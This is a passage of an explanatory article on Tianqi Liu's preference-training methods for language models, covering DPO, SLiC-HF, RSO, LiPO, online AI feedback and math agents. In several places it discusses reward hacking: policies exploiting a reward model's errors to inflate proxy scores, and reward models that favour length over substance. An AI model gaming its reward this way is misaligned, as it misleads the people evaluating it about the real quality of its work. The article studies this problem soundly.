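# Tianqi Liu's methods for training language models on preferences and for reward models that resist reward hacking

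## How are language models trained on preferences, and how did Tianqi Liu come to the problem?

Tianqi Liu, a researcher at Google DeepMind, works on training language models on preferences, which are records of which of two responses to a prompt a person or another model judged better. Liu is first author of three papers on the subject. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023), or RSO, Liu, Zhao and colleagues asked which responses a model should learn from. LiPO (2024) extended the training data from pairs of responses to ranked lists. In *RRM* (2024), Liu, Xiong and colleagues addressed reward models that favour length or formatting over substance.

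To make a chatbot, a developer first trains a model to predict large amounts of text, then fine-tunes it on example responses, and then trains it on preferences, which capture qualities such as tone that are hard to write down as a rule. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats preference training as one of three parts of what developers now call post-training, alongside fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The field focused much of its attention on preference training in early 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT.

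### From preference pairs to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Researchers call this distribution a policy and write it π(y | x). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces the SFT policy by raising the probability of example responses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave three reasons why SFT falls short. First, the training objective treats an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym alike. Second, it pushes the model to imitate poor examples along with good ones. Third, quality can drop when the model continues its own text, which differs from the human text it was trained on. Comparisons let people judge directly which response is better, and they are often easier to collect than expert answers. An annotator reads two responses to one prompt and picks the better one, which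 produces a preference pair with a chosen and a rejected response.

Two collections of such pairs recur in Liu's papers. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI built the first, Reddit TL;DR. They kept 123,169 Reddit posts whose authors had added a summary of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), and they released 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of such posts. Their hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so we shouldn't expect a model to predict these labels perfectly. The second collection comes from Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model and pick the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. They mostly let the crowdworkers decide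 what "helpful" meant. A separate part of the data covers harmful replies, but RSO uses only the helpfulness part and takes the chosen replies as its fine-tuning examples.

To turn choices into scores, most of this work assumes a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that people prefer one response to another depends on the difference:

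P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one unit raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. A reward model is a network trained to estimate r by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the preference pairs.

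### RLHF, and DPO as a way round it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy to produce responses that score well. Left alone, the policy would drift towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little. The objective therefore includes a penalty:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT policy. It is the average of log(π/π_SFT) over the policy's own responses, and β sets how strongly training penalizes it.

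This objective has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one, which equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt), with

π_opt(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so π_opt is the best policy. When β is small, this policy depends heavily on the reward model's scores. If two responses are equally likely under the SFT policy and their rewards differ by one unit, the optimal policy makes the better one 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, 7.4 times when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times when β is 0.1.

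Nobody can use the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. RLHF approaches the optimum by trial instead, usually with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization): sample responses, score them, adjust the policy, repeat. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid the loop. They solved the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π_opt/π_SFT) + β log Z(x). The awkward last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and no separate reward model. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

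−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_SFT(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_SFT(y⁻ | x)] )

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The steps are largest for pairs that the current policy ranks in the wrong order.

Critics of RLHF in 2023 complained that it used too much memory and was unstable. In the PPO set-up of Stiennon and colleagues, training uses four networks of equal size: the policy, a frozen copy of the SFT policy, the reward model, and a value network that estimates how well a half-written response will turn out. On instability, Rafailov and colleagues reported that PPO's summaries could be no better than the base model's when sampled with more randomness, and that a public PPO-trained dialogue model did not beat an untuned model of 2.8 billion parameters at any setting they tried. The dialogue result is weak evidence because it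 concerns only one downloaded model. On Reddit TL;DR, where they trained models with DPO and PPO from the same starting point, the gap was modest: GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%.

DPO also has a weakness, because it learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. These pairs are meant to be sampled from the SFT policy, but in practice people reuse public datasets, and the TL;DR pairs in the DPO experiments came from a different model. The policy gets no feedback on the responses it comes to write during training, and this problem motivated RSO.

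### Liu's route to the problem

Liu came from statistics. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists a 2017 Yale doctorate under Hongyu Zhao, with a thesis on brain gene expression data that included causal inference. *Learning Causal Networks via Additive Faithfulness* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2020), written with Zhao, showed how to recover a causal graph (a diagram of which variable influences which) from observational data. Liu later used causal graphs in RRM.

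The 2020 paper lists Liu at Google in New York, as does *A Deep Probabilistic Model for Customer Lifetime Value Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Miao, 2019), which forecasts how much a new customer will eventually spend. Liu's email username in the 2019 paper matches the one on the 2023 preference papers, so this is the same person, not one of the namesakes at two Chinese universities whom the bibliography dblp lists separately under *Tianqi Liu 0002*. Liu worked on representing news articles in 2021 and published a paper in May 2023 on distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one.

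The 2023 preference papers list Liu at Google Research. LiPO lists Liu at Google DeepMind, and dblp still gave that affiliation in May 2025. There seem to be no talks or posts in Liu's own words. The closest are the conference slides for RRM, which list eighteen names.

### SLiC-HF

Liu's first paper on preferences appeared in the same month as DPO, May 2023, and shared its aim of doing without reinforcement learning. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, with Liu as third author, adapted a method that some of them had published the year before. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, had observed that a model trained to imitate reference texts often fails to rank its own outputs by quality, and they corrected the ranking by each output's similarity to the reference. SLiC-HF puts human preference in the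 place of similarity. Its loss is

max(0, δ − log π(y⁺ | x) + log π(y⁻ | x)) − λ log π(y_ref | x)

The first term is a hinge loss with margin δ. It is positive while the chosen response is less than e^δ times as likely as the rejected one, and zero otherwise. With δ = 1, as in the experiments, training on a pair stops once the chosen response is about 2.7 times as likely. Unlike SLiC-HF, DPO measures each probability relative to the SFT policy, and its loss never reaches zero.

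The second term, the regularisation, rewards the policy for keeping some target text y_ref likely, either the human-written summary or the best of the model's own samples, and λ sets its weight. It serves the same purpose as the KL penalty without keeping a second copy of the SFT policy in memory. The policy may need little of this regularisation. When Liu and colleagues tested the loss again for RSO, they varied the weight from 0 to 500 and the win rate stayed between 90.1% and 90.8%, so they dropped the term. Perhaps the hinge loss is enough by itself to limit how far the policy moves, since its gradient is zero once the margin is met.

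The direct version of SLiC-HF trains on the human pairs as they are. The sample-and-rank version draws eight responses per prompt from the SFT policy and labels them with a model trained on the human pairs. Zhao and colleagues built two labelling models, each with 11 billion parameters. The pointwise reward model takes one summary and outputs "Good" or "Bad", and the probability of "Good" serves as the score. The pairwise ranking model takes two summaries and outputs "A" or "B". It is used to run a knockout tournament among the eight responses, and the seven matches yield seven preference pairs. On held-out human comparisons, the ranking model was right 73.2% of the time and the reward model 71.3%.

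They tested everything on Reddit TL;DR with a 770-million-parameter policy. The win rate below is the share of posts for which the ranking model preferred the policy's summary to the human-written one.

| Training method | Average words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT policy | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| More fine-tuning on the chosen human-labelled summaries | 31.2 | 51.7% |
| More fine-tuning on the best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.4% |
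| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank with reward model | 38.4 | 82.4% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank with ranking model | 38.0 | 86.2% |

The rejected responses evidently contain much of the information. With the same ranking model and the same number of samples, imitating the winning responses gave 65%, while contrasting them with the rejected ones gave 86%. A larger policy also helped, reaching 96.1% at 11 billion parameters, but drawing 64 samples instead of eight made almost no difference.

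In the table, the direct version scores nearly as well as the version with sampling, but its summaries kept getting longer throughout training. The researchers used the ranking model to pick the checkpoint that scored 82.9%, so even this version relied on a model of preferences. They suspected that the summaries in the human preference pairs, which other models had generated, differed too much from what their own policy would generate.

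Using the ranking model both to label the training pairs and to evaluate the results is circular, but human raters gave some independent support. They compared four summaries for each of 100 posts and chose the one from SLiC-HF (sample-and-rank, with the ranking model) 73% of the time, the human-written one 13%, and those from the SFT policy and the further fine-tuned model 5% each.

To compare SLiC-HF with RLHF, Zhao and colleagues asked raters to judge their models' summaries against the published outputs of OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter model, rather than training a PPO model themselves. The two SFT policies were about level, with a 56–44 split in favour of the Google model that was not statistically significant. SLiC-HF beat the PPO model by a significant 66–34 when it used the ranking model, but its 56–44 lead with the reward model was not significant. Its summaries were also longer,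 at 37 and 38 words against 33, and the two methods were roughly equal when the researchers compared summaries of similar length. Stiennon and colleagues had also found that length explained about a third of the gap between human-feedback training and supervised training. These results suggest that SLiC-HF is competitive with PPO, but they don't show that it is better, especially as the two systems differ in architecture and in the size of the model that supplies the preferences.

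The evidence for SLiC-HF's efficiency is stronger. During training, it needs memory for one network, while PPO needs memory for four. Both methods sample about a million summaries, but SLiC-HF draws them all from one fixed policy, so the sampling can run in parallel before training begins. PPO can sample each batch only after the previous update. SLiC-HF still needs a trained ranking model, though, and smaller ones did not train reliably.

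### Two ways of keeping score

RSO also reports the win rate in the table, under the name proxy reward. It measures how often the reward model that guided training judges a policy's response better than a reference text. A policy can raise this number by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, so Liu and colleagues added a second win rate, AutoSxS (automatic side-by-side), judged by a separate large language model. They gave this judge, Google's PaLM 2-L, a few worked examples and had it compare each pair of responses eight times, four of them in reverse order, to cancel any preference for the first or second position. Dialogue has no human-written answers, so the reference is the chosen reply in the dataset.

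The two measures can give very different win rates. In RSO's experiments on Reddit TL;DR, a nearly unchanged version of sample-and-rank SLiC won 90.2% of comparisons by proxy reward and 67.3% by AutoSxS. Some of that gap may be due to AutoSxS being a stricter judge. A separate judge can also be biased. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, when asked only which summary was better, favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

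## Which responses should a model learn from?

DPO can learn from responses written by any model, but in RSO, Liu and colleagues argued that it matters which model they come from. Training aims to estimate the optimal policy π_opt, and they reasoned from statistics that the natural way to estimate a distribution is to draw samples from it. DPO reuses existing datasets and SLiC-HF samples from the SFT policy, so neither samples from π_opt. RSO tries to sample from π_opt itself, or from the best available approximation to it.

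### Does the source of the pairs matter?

In principle, the pairs DPO learns from don't have to come from π_opt. DPO rests on an equation that expresses the probability of people preferring one response to another in terms of π_opt and π_SFT. As Liu and colleagues noted, this equation holds for any two responses. Given unlimited pairs covering every possible response, and a policy flexible enough to represent π_opt exactly, DPO would recover π_opt using pairs from any source. The claim in RSO's abstract that the maximum-likelihood estimate requires pairs from π_opt is too strong, because a method that maximises the probability of the labels, given the pairs, is maximum likelihood wherever the pairs came from.

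Better pairs matter because data is limited and models are imperfect. A straight line fitted to a curve is roughly right near the data points and wrong elsewhere. Similarly, a language model with 770 million parameters can't represent every preference exactly, so it makes its largest errors on kinds of response that the pairs rarely contain. A policy trained on pairs of clumsy summaries learns to rank clumsy summaries but learns little about ranking good ones, which it should be writing by the end of training.

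Nobody can sample from π_opt itself, so RSO samples from the policy that would be optimal for a reward model trained on the same existing pairs. As Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, this moves the mismatch into the reward model rather than removing it. Liu and colleagues argue that comparing two responses is easier to learn than writing a good one, so a reward model learns more from the same pairs than a policy would.

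### How RSO samples

RSO starts with a pairwise reward model of the same kind and size as SLiC-HF's ranking model. On dialogue it agreed with held-out human choices 70% of the time, slightly less often than on summaries. To score a response, RSO compares it with one baseline response from the SFT policy. If the reward model gives the response a probability p of winning, its score is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A response with an 88% chance of beating the baseline scores about 2, and one with an even chance scores 0.

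The next step is a standard statistical technique called rejection sampling. One draws from a distribution that is easy to sample, here the SFT policy, and throws some draws away at random so that the rest follow the distribution one wants. The chance of keeping a response should be proportional to π_opt/π_SFT, scaled so that the largest value is 1. That ratio equals exp(r/β)/Z(x), so dividing by the largest ratio cancels Z(x) and leaves

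probability of accepting y = exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β)

For each prompt, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Sample 64 responses from the SFT policy and score them.
2. Find r_max, the highest score among the responses not yet accepted.
3. For each remaining response, draw a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and accept the response if the number is below exp((r − r_max)/β).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are eight accepted responses.
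5. Split the eight into four pairs and have the reward model label each pair.

Suppose three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0. At β = 0.5, their acceptance probabilities in the first pass are 1, 0.135 and 0.018, so the best response is usually the only one accepted. At β = 5 they are 1, 0.82 and 0.67, which is close to using the SFT policy's samples unfiltered. Once the best response is accepted and removed, r_max drops to 1 and the second response is certain to be accepted in the next round. With only 64 candidates, the eight accepted responses therefore follow π_opt only approximately. The paper's proof assumes that the number of candidates goes to infinity.

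As β approaches 0, each round accepts only the top-scoring response that remains, so RSO becomes picking the top k of N samples. Anthropic and the developers of Meta's Llama 2 had already used that method under the name "rejection sampling". Liu and colleagues objected that it invites reward hacking because it relies entirely on the reward model. This is a reasonable worry, since if a reward model's preferences differ from people's on more than a quarter of comparisons, some of the responses it ranks highest out of 64 will be overrated. With a larger β, RSO accepts some lower-scoring responses and the sample stays closer to the SFT policy.

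Their experiment doesn't settle the point, though. They tried β at 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on Reddit TL;DR, and 0.5 did best, but they measured this by proxy reward, which reward hacking should inflate. If β = 0 had caused hacking, one would expect a high proxy reward and a poor score from an independent judge, but its proxy reward was lower than that of β = 0.5. Perhaps the top eight of 64 responses are too alike to make informative pairs.

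### DPO and SLiC as classifiers

RSO also compares losses for training on these pairs. Both DPO and SLiC can be seen as classifiers that predict which response in a pair won. Let z be the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, with a separate weight γ in place of β. The DPO loss is then log(1 + e^(−z)), the logistic regression loss. Support vector machines, another type of classifier, use the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z). SLiC also uses a hinge loss but leaves out the division by π_SFT, so the policy has to make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one in absolute terms, even when the chosen one is much longer and so starts out far less likely. Liu and colleagues restored the division and called the resulting loss hinge-norm.

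When trained on RSO's pairs, models using the logistic loss won 71.9% of AutoSxS comparisons on TL;DR, compared with 70.8% for hinge-norm and 69.3% for SLiC's original hinge. The gaps were wider on helpfulness, where the win rates were 41.0%, 38.6% and 32.6%, respectively. The original hinge had the highest proxy reward on TL;DR, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign of reward hacking. But a second reward model, built on a different language model, also ranked the original hinge first. Both reward models were trained on the same human pairs, so they may make the same errors. Human raters had no consistent preference between the logistic loss and hinge-norm.

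DPO uses the same β in its loss as in the KL penalty, but RSO gives the loss its own coefficient, γ. Liu and colleagues tuned the two separately and chose β = 0.5 for sampling and γ = 0.05 for the loss. Taken literally, this undercuts the statistical argument, because a logistic loss with γ = 0.05 has its optimum at π_SFT · exp(r/0.05)/Z(x), a policy ten times as sensitive to the reward as the one that supplies the samples. RSO's pairs therefore come from a policy that is better than the SFT policy but is not the one RSO is estimating.

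### What the experiments found

The main comparison holds the logistic loss and the 770-million-parameter policy fixed and changes only the pairs. For the human judgements, 47 raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk picked the best of three responses. Three raters judged each item, and a majority vote decided the winner. The shares don't add up to 100% because some items had no clear winner.

| Source of the pairs | TL;DR, AutoSxS | TL;DR, human choice | Helpfulness, AutoSxS | Helpfulness, human choice |
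|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human-labelled pairs (DPO) | 67.72% | 21% | 24.01% | 15% |
| SFT policy, labelled by the reward model | 69.02% | 10% | 39.56% | 22% |
| RSO | 71.86% | 48% | 40.98% | 31% |

On helpfulness, AutoSxS shows a 17-point gain over DPO, and more than 15 of those points come from sampling responses from the SFT policy and labeling them with the reward model, before any rejection sampling. On TL;DR the total gain is only four points, most of it from rejection sampling. Human raters saw a larger benefit from rejection sampling than AutoSxS did. On TL;DR they even preferred DPO to the SFT-sampled policy, which AutoSxS rated slightly above DPO, so AutoSxS differences of a point or two are probably weak evidence.

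RSO's advantage can't come entirely from using an 11-billion-parameter reward model to train a much smaller policy, because it persisted when Liu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter policy too. With the larger policy, RSO's lead over DPO on helpfulness was still 17.5 points (70.3% against 52.8%). Its lead on TL;DR shrank to one point (86.0% against 85.0%), as one would expect if the source of the pairs matters less to a more flexible model. The method also transferred somewhat to news. Trained only on Reddit preferences, the smaller RSO policy won 39.7% of comparisons on CNN and Daily Mail articles, against 37.4% for DPO.

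Liu and colleagues came close to RSO's results with a simpler method, running SLiC-HF's knockout tournament on all 64 SFT samples to get 63 pairs per prompt. Winners reappear in later rounds, so high-scoring responses end up in more of the pairs. This reached 71.1% on TL;DR, compared with 71.9% for RSO and 68.8% for pairing the same 64 samples without further rounds. Training on better responses seems to matter more than the rule for selecting them. However, RSO uses only four pairs per prompt, and its sampling and ranking took less than a tenth of the total training time.

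Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with PPO because, they said, they lacked expertise in RLHF. The paper also doesn't report response lengths, even though SLiC-HF's earlier lead over a PPO model largely disappeared when summaries of similar length were compared.

A later comparison by other researchers was less favourable to RSO. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) proposed a method meant to find a good policy as long as either its preference model or its reference policy is right. Their conference slides, *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*, include RSO as a baseline for models trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. They tested the models on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares each response with one from a fixed opponent. After a correction for length, RSO won 80.62% of comparisons and DPO won 83.90%.

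The slides omit the base model, the opponent, RSO's β and its number of samples, so the result can't show that RSO is worse in general. It is still plausible, though. PPO also did poorly on dialogue in this work, and Xu and colleagues suspected errors in the reward model. If the RSO baseline used the same reward model, those errors would have affected both which responses it kept and how it labelled them. DPO avoids this problem because it has no separate reward model.

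### Fresh pairs during training

RSO draws all its samples before training begins, so they stay the same while the policy changes. Guo and colleagues, including Liu, who contributed to the initial code, drew new samples at every training step. Their method, online AI feedback, samples two responses from the current policy and prompts a large language model to choose the better one, showing it the pair in both orders. It then updates the policy with DPO, SLiC or a similar loss, without needing a reward model.

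The experiments used PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, as the model being trained and the much larger PaLM 2-L as the judge. On TL;DR summarization, human raters preferred online DPO to DPO on fixed human-labelled pairs by 64% to 8%, and rated the rest as ties. On helpfulness, the split was 59% to 20%. Online DPO produced longer responses, but its TL;DR summaries also got higher ratings than summaries of similar length from the other methods.

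The results of online DPO depend heavily on the model that judges the responses. With a judge the same size as the policy, online DPO won only 36% of TL;DR comparisons with ordinary DPO, according to Gemini Pro, though human raters scored the two about level. A medium-sized judge raised the win rate to 47%, and PaLM 2-L raised it to 82%. Training on fresh responses therefore doesn't make up for poor labels. The judge's instructions also have a strong effect. Asking it to favour "helpful and very short" responses cut their average length from about 120 tokens to 40 and their human quality score from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5.

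### Models that use a code interpreter

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024), on which Liu is last author, applies preference training to models that solve mathematics problems by writing Python. The model reasons and writes code, an interpreter returns the code's output, and the model continues, for up to six rounds. Each preference pair contains one attempt with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer, so checking the answer replaces a reward model.

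Part of each attempt is interpreter output. Ordinary DPO would train the model to predict that output, including long error messages. The multi-turn loss masks it and sums the log-probability ratios only over the model's own tokens. This is exact if the same code always produces the same output. In a conversation with a person, whose replies vary, the derivation has an extra term that the loss omits.

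After three rounds of sampling and training, a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters improved from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set. Without the masking, it reached 81.7% and 48.9%. Training mainly made the model more reliable and did little to widen the range of problems it could solve, since the trained and untrained models solved about the same number when given more than 16 attempts at each problem.

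For each problem, the researchers took 20 attempts from the current model and 10 from the previous round's model. When all 30 came from the current model, the MATH score was only 49.5%. By the last round, about three-quarters of the attempts were correct and the attempts had become less varied, so the older model's attempts probably provided useful contrasts.

### On-policy and fixed data since 2025

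Later work has generally favoured on-policy data, with reservations. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) reports that on-policy DPO beat training on fixed pairs and improved steadily with each round, while some existing methods got worse with more rounds. It also describes a way of choosing pairs, computed before training, that guarantees convergence in two rounds. Choosing pairs well can evidently offset some of the disadvantage of choosing them in advance.

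*P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, argues that fixed pairs can be wasteful because DPO's gradient vanishes when the chosen response is nearly impossible under the reference policy. As stated, this can't be right at the start of training, when the policy and the reference are identical. Their ratio is then 1, and every pair has a weight of one half, however unlikely its responses. A weaker version of the claim holds later in training. Suppose the chosen response starts with probability e^−200 and training raises it to e^−150. With β = 0.1 and the rejected response's probability unchanged, the weight on that pair falls below 1%, so DPO treats the pair as nearly solved, although the policy will still practically never write the chosen response.

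Relying too heavily on on-policy data can also make training unstable and sharply lower performance, according to earlier work cited in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which treats the question of when such data help as open. Fully online methods also take more resources, because they need a judge throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which developers generate one batch of responses from the current policy before training and mix the resulting pairs with existing ones. RSO also samples once, in advance, but uses the existing pairs only to train the reward model.

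## Does a ranked list teach more than a pair?

RSO selects eight responses per prompt and splits them into four pairs, although eight responses allow 28 comparisons. In *LiPO* (listwise preference optimization), Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) ranked all the responses to a prompt and trained the policy on the whole list. Lists also take less work to collect, because an annotator can read a prompt once and rank several responses to it, and a model can sample several responses without processing the prompt again each time. Liu and colleagues looked for a suitable loss in learning to rank, the field that trains search engines to order documents.

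### From search results to responses

A search engine learns from queries whose documents people have graded for relevance. It gives each document a score, and training adjusts the scores so that sorting by them puts the most relevant documents first. In LiPO, the prompt takes the place of the query and the responses take the place of the documents. The score of response i is

s_i = β log[π(y_i | x) / π_SFT(y_i | x)]

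Each response has a score that is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. Each response also has a label between 0 and 1 for its quality, and the loss measures how badly the scores fit the labels.

Some of the losses used for preference training are old ranking losses. The *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview*, about a 2010 competition, lists RankSVM's hinge loss and RankNet's logistic loss among the standard ways to learn from pairs of documents. With two responses per prompt, RankNet's loss is the same as DPO's, and RankSVM's is the same as hinge-norm, RSO's version of SLiC. For a longer list, the total loss is the sum over every pair of responses with different labels.

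The Plackett–Luce model instead assigns a probability to a complete ranking. It treats ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on:

P(y₁ first, y₂ second, …, y_K last) = product over k = 1, …, K of e^(s_k) / (e^(s_k) + e^(s_(k+1)) + … + e^(s_K))

If three responses have equal scores, each of the six possible orders has probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/6. With two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. The negative logarithm of an order's probability is a loss that ranking researchers call ListMLE. The DPO paper mentioned a Plackett–Luce version of DPO but reported no experiments with it.

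### Where the ranking expertise came from

Most of Liu's earlier work was on other subjects. Google's list of Liu's publications includes papers on customer value, text encoders, news articles and distillation. Much of the ranking expertise evidently came from coauthors. LiPO lists Zhen Qin as an equal first author, and its last author, Xuanhui Wang, had led the 2018 paper on LambdaLoss, the family of losses that LiPO recommends.

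Qin had also led an earlier paper on which Liu was eighth of twelve authors. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (Qin, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) had a language model rank search results by comparing them two at a time. The method prompts the model with each pair of passages in both orders. A passage gets a point if it wins both times, and each gets half a point if the two answers conflict. On a 2020 search benchmark, an open model with 20 billion parameters scored 70.7 this way, about the same as a GPT-4 method at 70.6. On the 2019 edition, the GPT-4 method led by 75.6 to 72.4.

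LiPO labels responses in much the same way. It samples eight responses from the SFT policy, then an 11-billion-parameter reward model compares every pair. Each response's label is its average probability of winning.

### What LiPO-λ changes

Liu and colleagues found two faults in earlier losses. Pairwise losses are calculated on each pair separately, so they penalize misordering the two best responses as much as misordering the two worst. The second fault is that nearly all the losses in use, including Plackett–Luce, depend only on the order of the labels, not the distances between them. For example, an order-only loss does not distinguish a list labeled (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) from one labeled (0.51, 0.50, 0.49), although the first has a clear winner and a clear loser and the second has three nearly equal responses.

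Their method, LiPO-λ, keeps the DPO loss for each pair but multiplies it by a weight Δ. With ψ for the label and τ for a response's position when the current policy's scores are sorted from high to low, the loss is

sum over pairs with ψ_i > ψ_j of Δ_ij · log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

Δ_ij = |G_i − G_j| · |1/D(τ_i) − 1/D(τ_j)|, where G_i = 2^(ψ_i) − 1 and D(τ) = log(1 + τ)

The gain, G, makes a pair's weight depend on how far apart its labels are. In the first example list, the top and bottom responses have gains of 0.986 and 0.007, a difference of 0.979. In the second list, the gains are 0.424 and 0.404, a difference of 0.020. If the responses hold the same positions in both lists, LiPO-λ therefore weights the top–bottom pair about fifty times as heavily in the first list.

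D is the rank discount, which makes a pair's weight depend on where its two responses rank in the whole list. With logarithms to base 2, the second factor is 0.37 for the responses in positions 1 and 2 but only 0.018 for those in positions 7 and 8. The positions come from the policy's current scores, so the weights change during training.

The product of the two factors is how much discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure of search quality (the sum of G_i/D(τ_i) over the list), would change if the two responses swapped places. *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (Burges, Ragno and Le, 2006) explains that such measures are hard to optimise directly because they depend on the scores only through the sorted order. A small change in a score usually leaves the order unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Weighting a smooth pairwise loss avoids this problem and has worked well in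 search. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) reports that a combination of rankers built on the idea won a track of the Yahoo competition.

The rank discount is harder to justify for a chatbot than for a search engine. People searching look mainly at the first few results, but a chatbot's user usually sees only one response. The first-ranked response is also the one whose probability has risen most since fine-tuning, but it may still be unlikely. However, when Liu and colleagues tested the discount, replacing either factor with a constant gave worse results on both of their main datasets.

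The weights change how much each pair affects training, but they don't set how far apart the scores of its two responses should end up. Even when the responses are labelled 0.51 and 0.49, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens.

### Results against DPO on the same lists

The main experiments compare losses on the same lists of eight responses, using a 770-million-parameter policy and β = 0.05. DPO and hinge-norm train on every pair in the list with equal weights. The ± figures are 95% intervals. Human raters again chose the best of three responses.

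| Loss | TL;DR, AutoSxS | TL;DR, human choice | Helpfulness, AutoSxS | Helpfulness, human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error between score and label | 39.94 ± 1.22% | – | 21.97 ± 0.85% | – |
| Hinge-norm, all pairs | 67.16 ± 1.15% | – | 42.07 ± 1.01% | – |
| DPO, all pairs | 67.09 ± 1.17% | 19% | 44.80 ± 1.00% | 20% |
| Plackett–Luce | 67.13 ± 1.08% | 16% | 43.25 ± 1.02% | 20% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.26 ± 1.05% | 40% | 47.90 ± 0.98% | 27% |

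On helpfulness, LiPO-λ leads DPO by three points and the intervals are well apart. On TL;DR, the lead is 1.2 points and the intervals overlap, so AutoSxS alone doesn't establish a difference. Human raters, by contrast, preferred LiPO-λ by a large margin on TL;DR and a smaller one on helpfulness. Their average quality scores were closer, at 3.80 out of 5 for LiPO-λ and 3.63 for DPO on TL;DR, and 3.72 and 3.66 on helpfulness. LiPO-λ probably improves on DPO here, but by how much is uncertain.

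Squared error does badly because it fits each response's score separately, so the prompt-dependent term in the DPO derivation never cancels. It trains the policy to give a middling response, labelled 0.5, a score of 0.5. With β = 0.05, the policy would have to make that response e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as it was under the SFT policy.

With an 11-billion-parameter policy, LiPO-λ's lead over DPO shrank to one point on helpfulness but stayed about the same on TL;DR. LiPO-λ won 69.8% of AutoSxS comparisons on helpfulness and DPO won 68.8%; on TL;DR they won 83.8% and 82.4%. The two methods' intervals overlap on both tasks. Human raters judging the larger models' TL;DR summaries chose LiPO-λ 27% of the time, DPO 25% and Plackett–Luce 19%.

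Liu and colleagues also varied the list length on TL;DR. Most losses did better with more than two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving as the lists grew. Longer lists also provide more sampled and labelled text per prompt, so part of this benefit comes from having more data.

In RSO's experiments, choosing eight of 64 responses by rejection sampling raised the TL;DR win rate by 2.8 points, more than LiPO's weights did. Liu and colleagues did not try LiPO-λ on responses chosen that way.

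The last experiment used lists ranked by people, with no reward model. The data came from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and included 2,600 training prompts and 155 validation prompts, with three responses each. LiPO-λ won 27.10% of comparisons, DPO 25.48% and Plackett–Luce 23.54%. LiPO-λ's lead over DPO is only two and a half of the 155 prompts, counting a tie as half, which is very weak evidence that it is better. The experiment also can't test whether using the distances between labels helps, because people supplied only an order and every list received the same three labels, about 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17.

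### Tests by other researchers

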